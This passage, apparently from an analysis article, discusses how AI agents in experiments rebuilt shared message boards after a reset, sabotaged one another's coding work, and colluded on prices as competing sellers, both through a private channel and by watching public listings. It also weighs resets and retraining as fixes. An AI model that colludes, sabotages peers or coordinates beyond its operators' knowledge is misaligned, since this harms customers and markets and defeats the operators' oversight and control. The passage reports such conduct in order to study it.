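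Resetting an agent can clear bad habits from its context, but this works only if someone also clears the shared records and removes the cause of the behaviour. OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July when it replaced the shared storage system. By 8 July, new agents with similar tasks and access to the new system had created two more boards, with no memory of the first.

Retraining can go further than a reset, because a developer can correct the model once and install the new version everywhere. Newer models sometimes behave better, as with the smaller team gap in Opus 4.5. But the developer must know what caused the misconduct and must control every copy, which is impossible once others have downloaded the parameters. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR wants investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the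 planned fixes would address the cause. If a fix introduces a new fault, retraining installs that fault in every copy too.

Agents don't normally have friendships or debts of gratitude that would lead them to cover for a colleague. Even copies of the same model consistently began to sabotage one another's work when Anthropic told three of them to convert one program into three different languages, without telling any of them about the others. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

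Agents' lack of old loyalties protects an organisation only if they also have no other reason to collude. On the message board, a common obstacle and a readiness to help were enough to unite hundreds of agents that had never met. In another of Anthropic's experiments, competing sellers with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed the channel, the sellers still matched prices to the penny by watching the public listings. An operator who wants independent agents therefore has to consider their goals and what they can see of one another, as well as what they remember.
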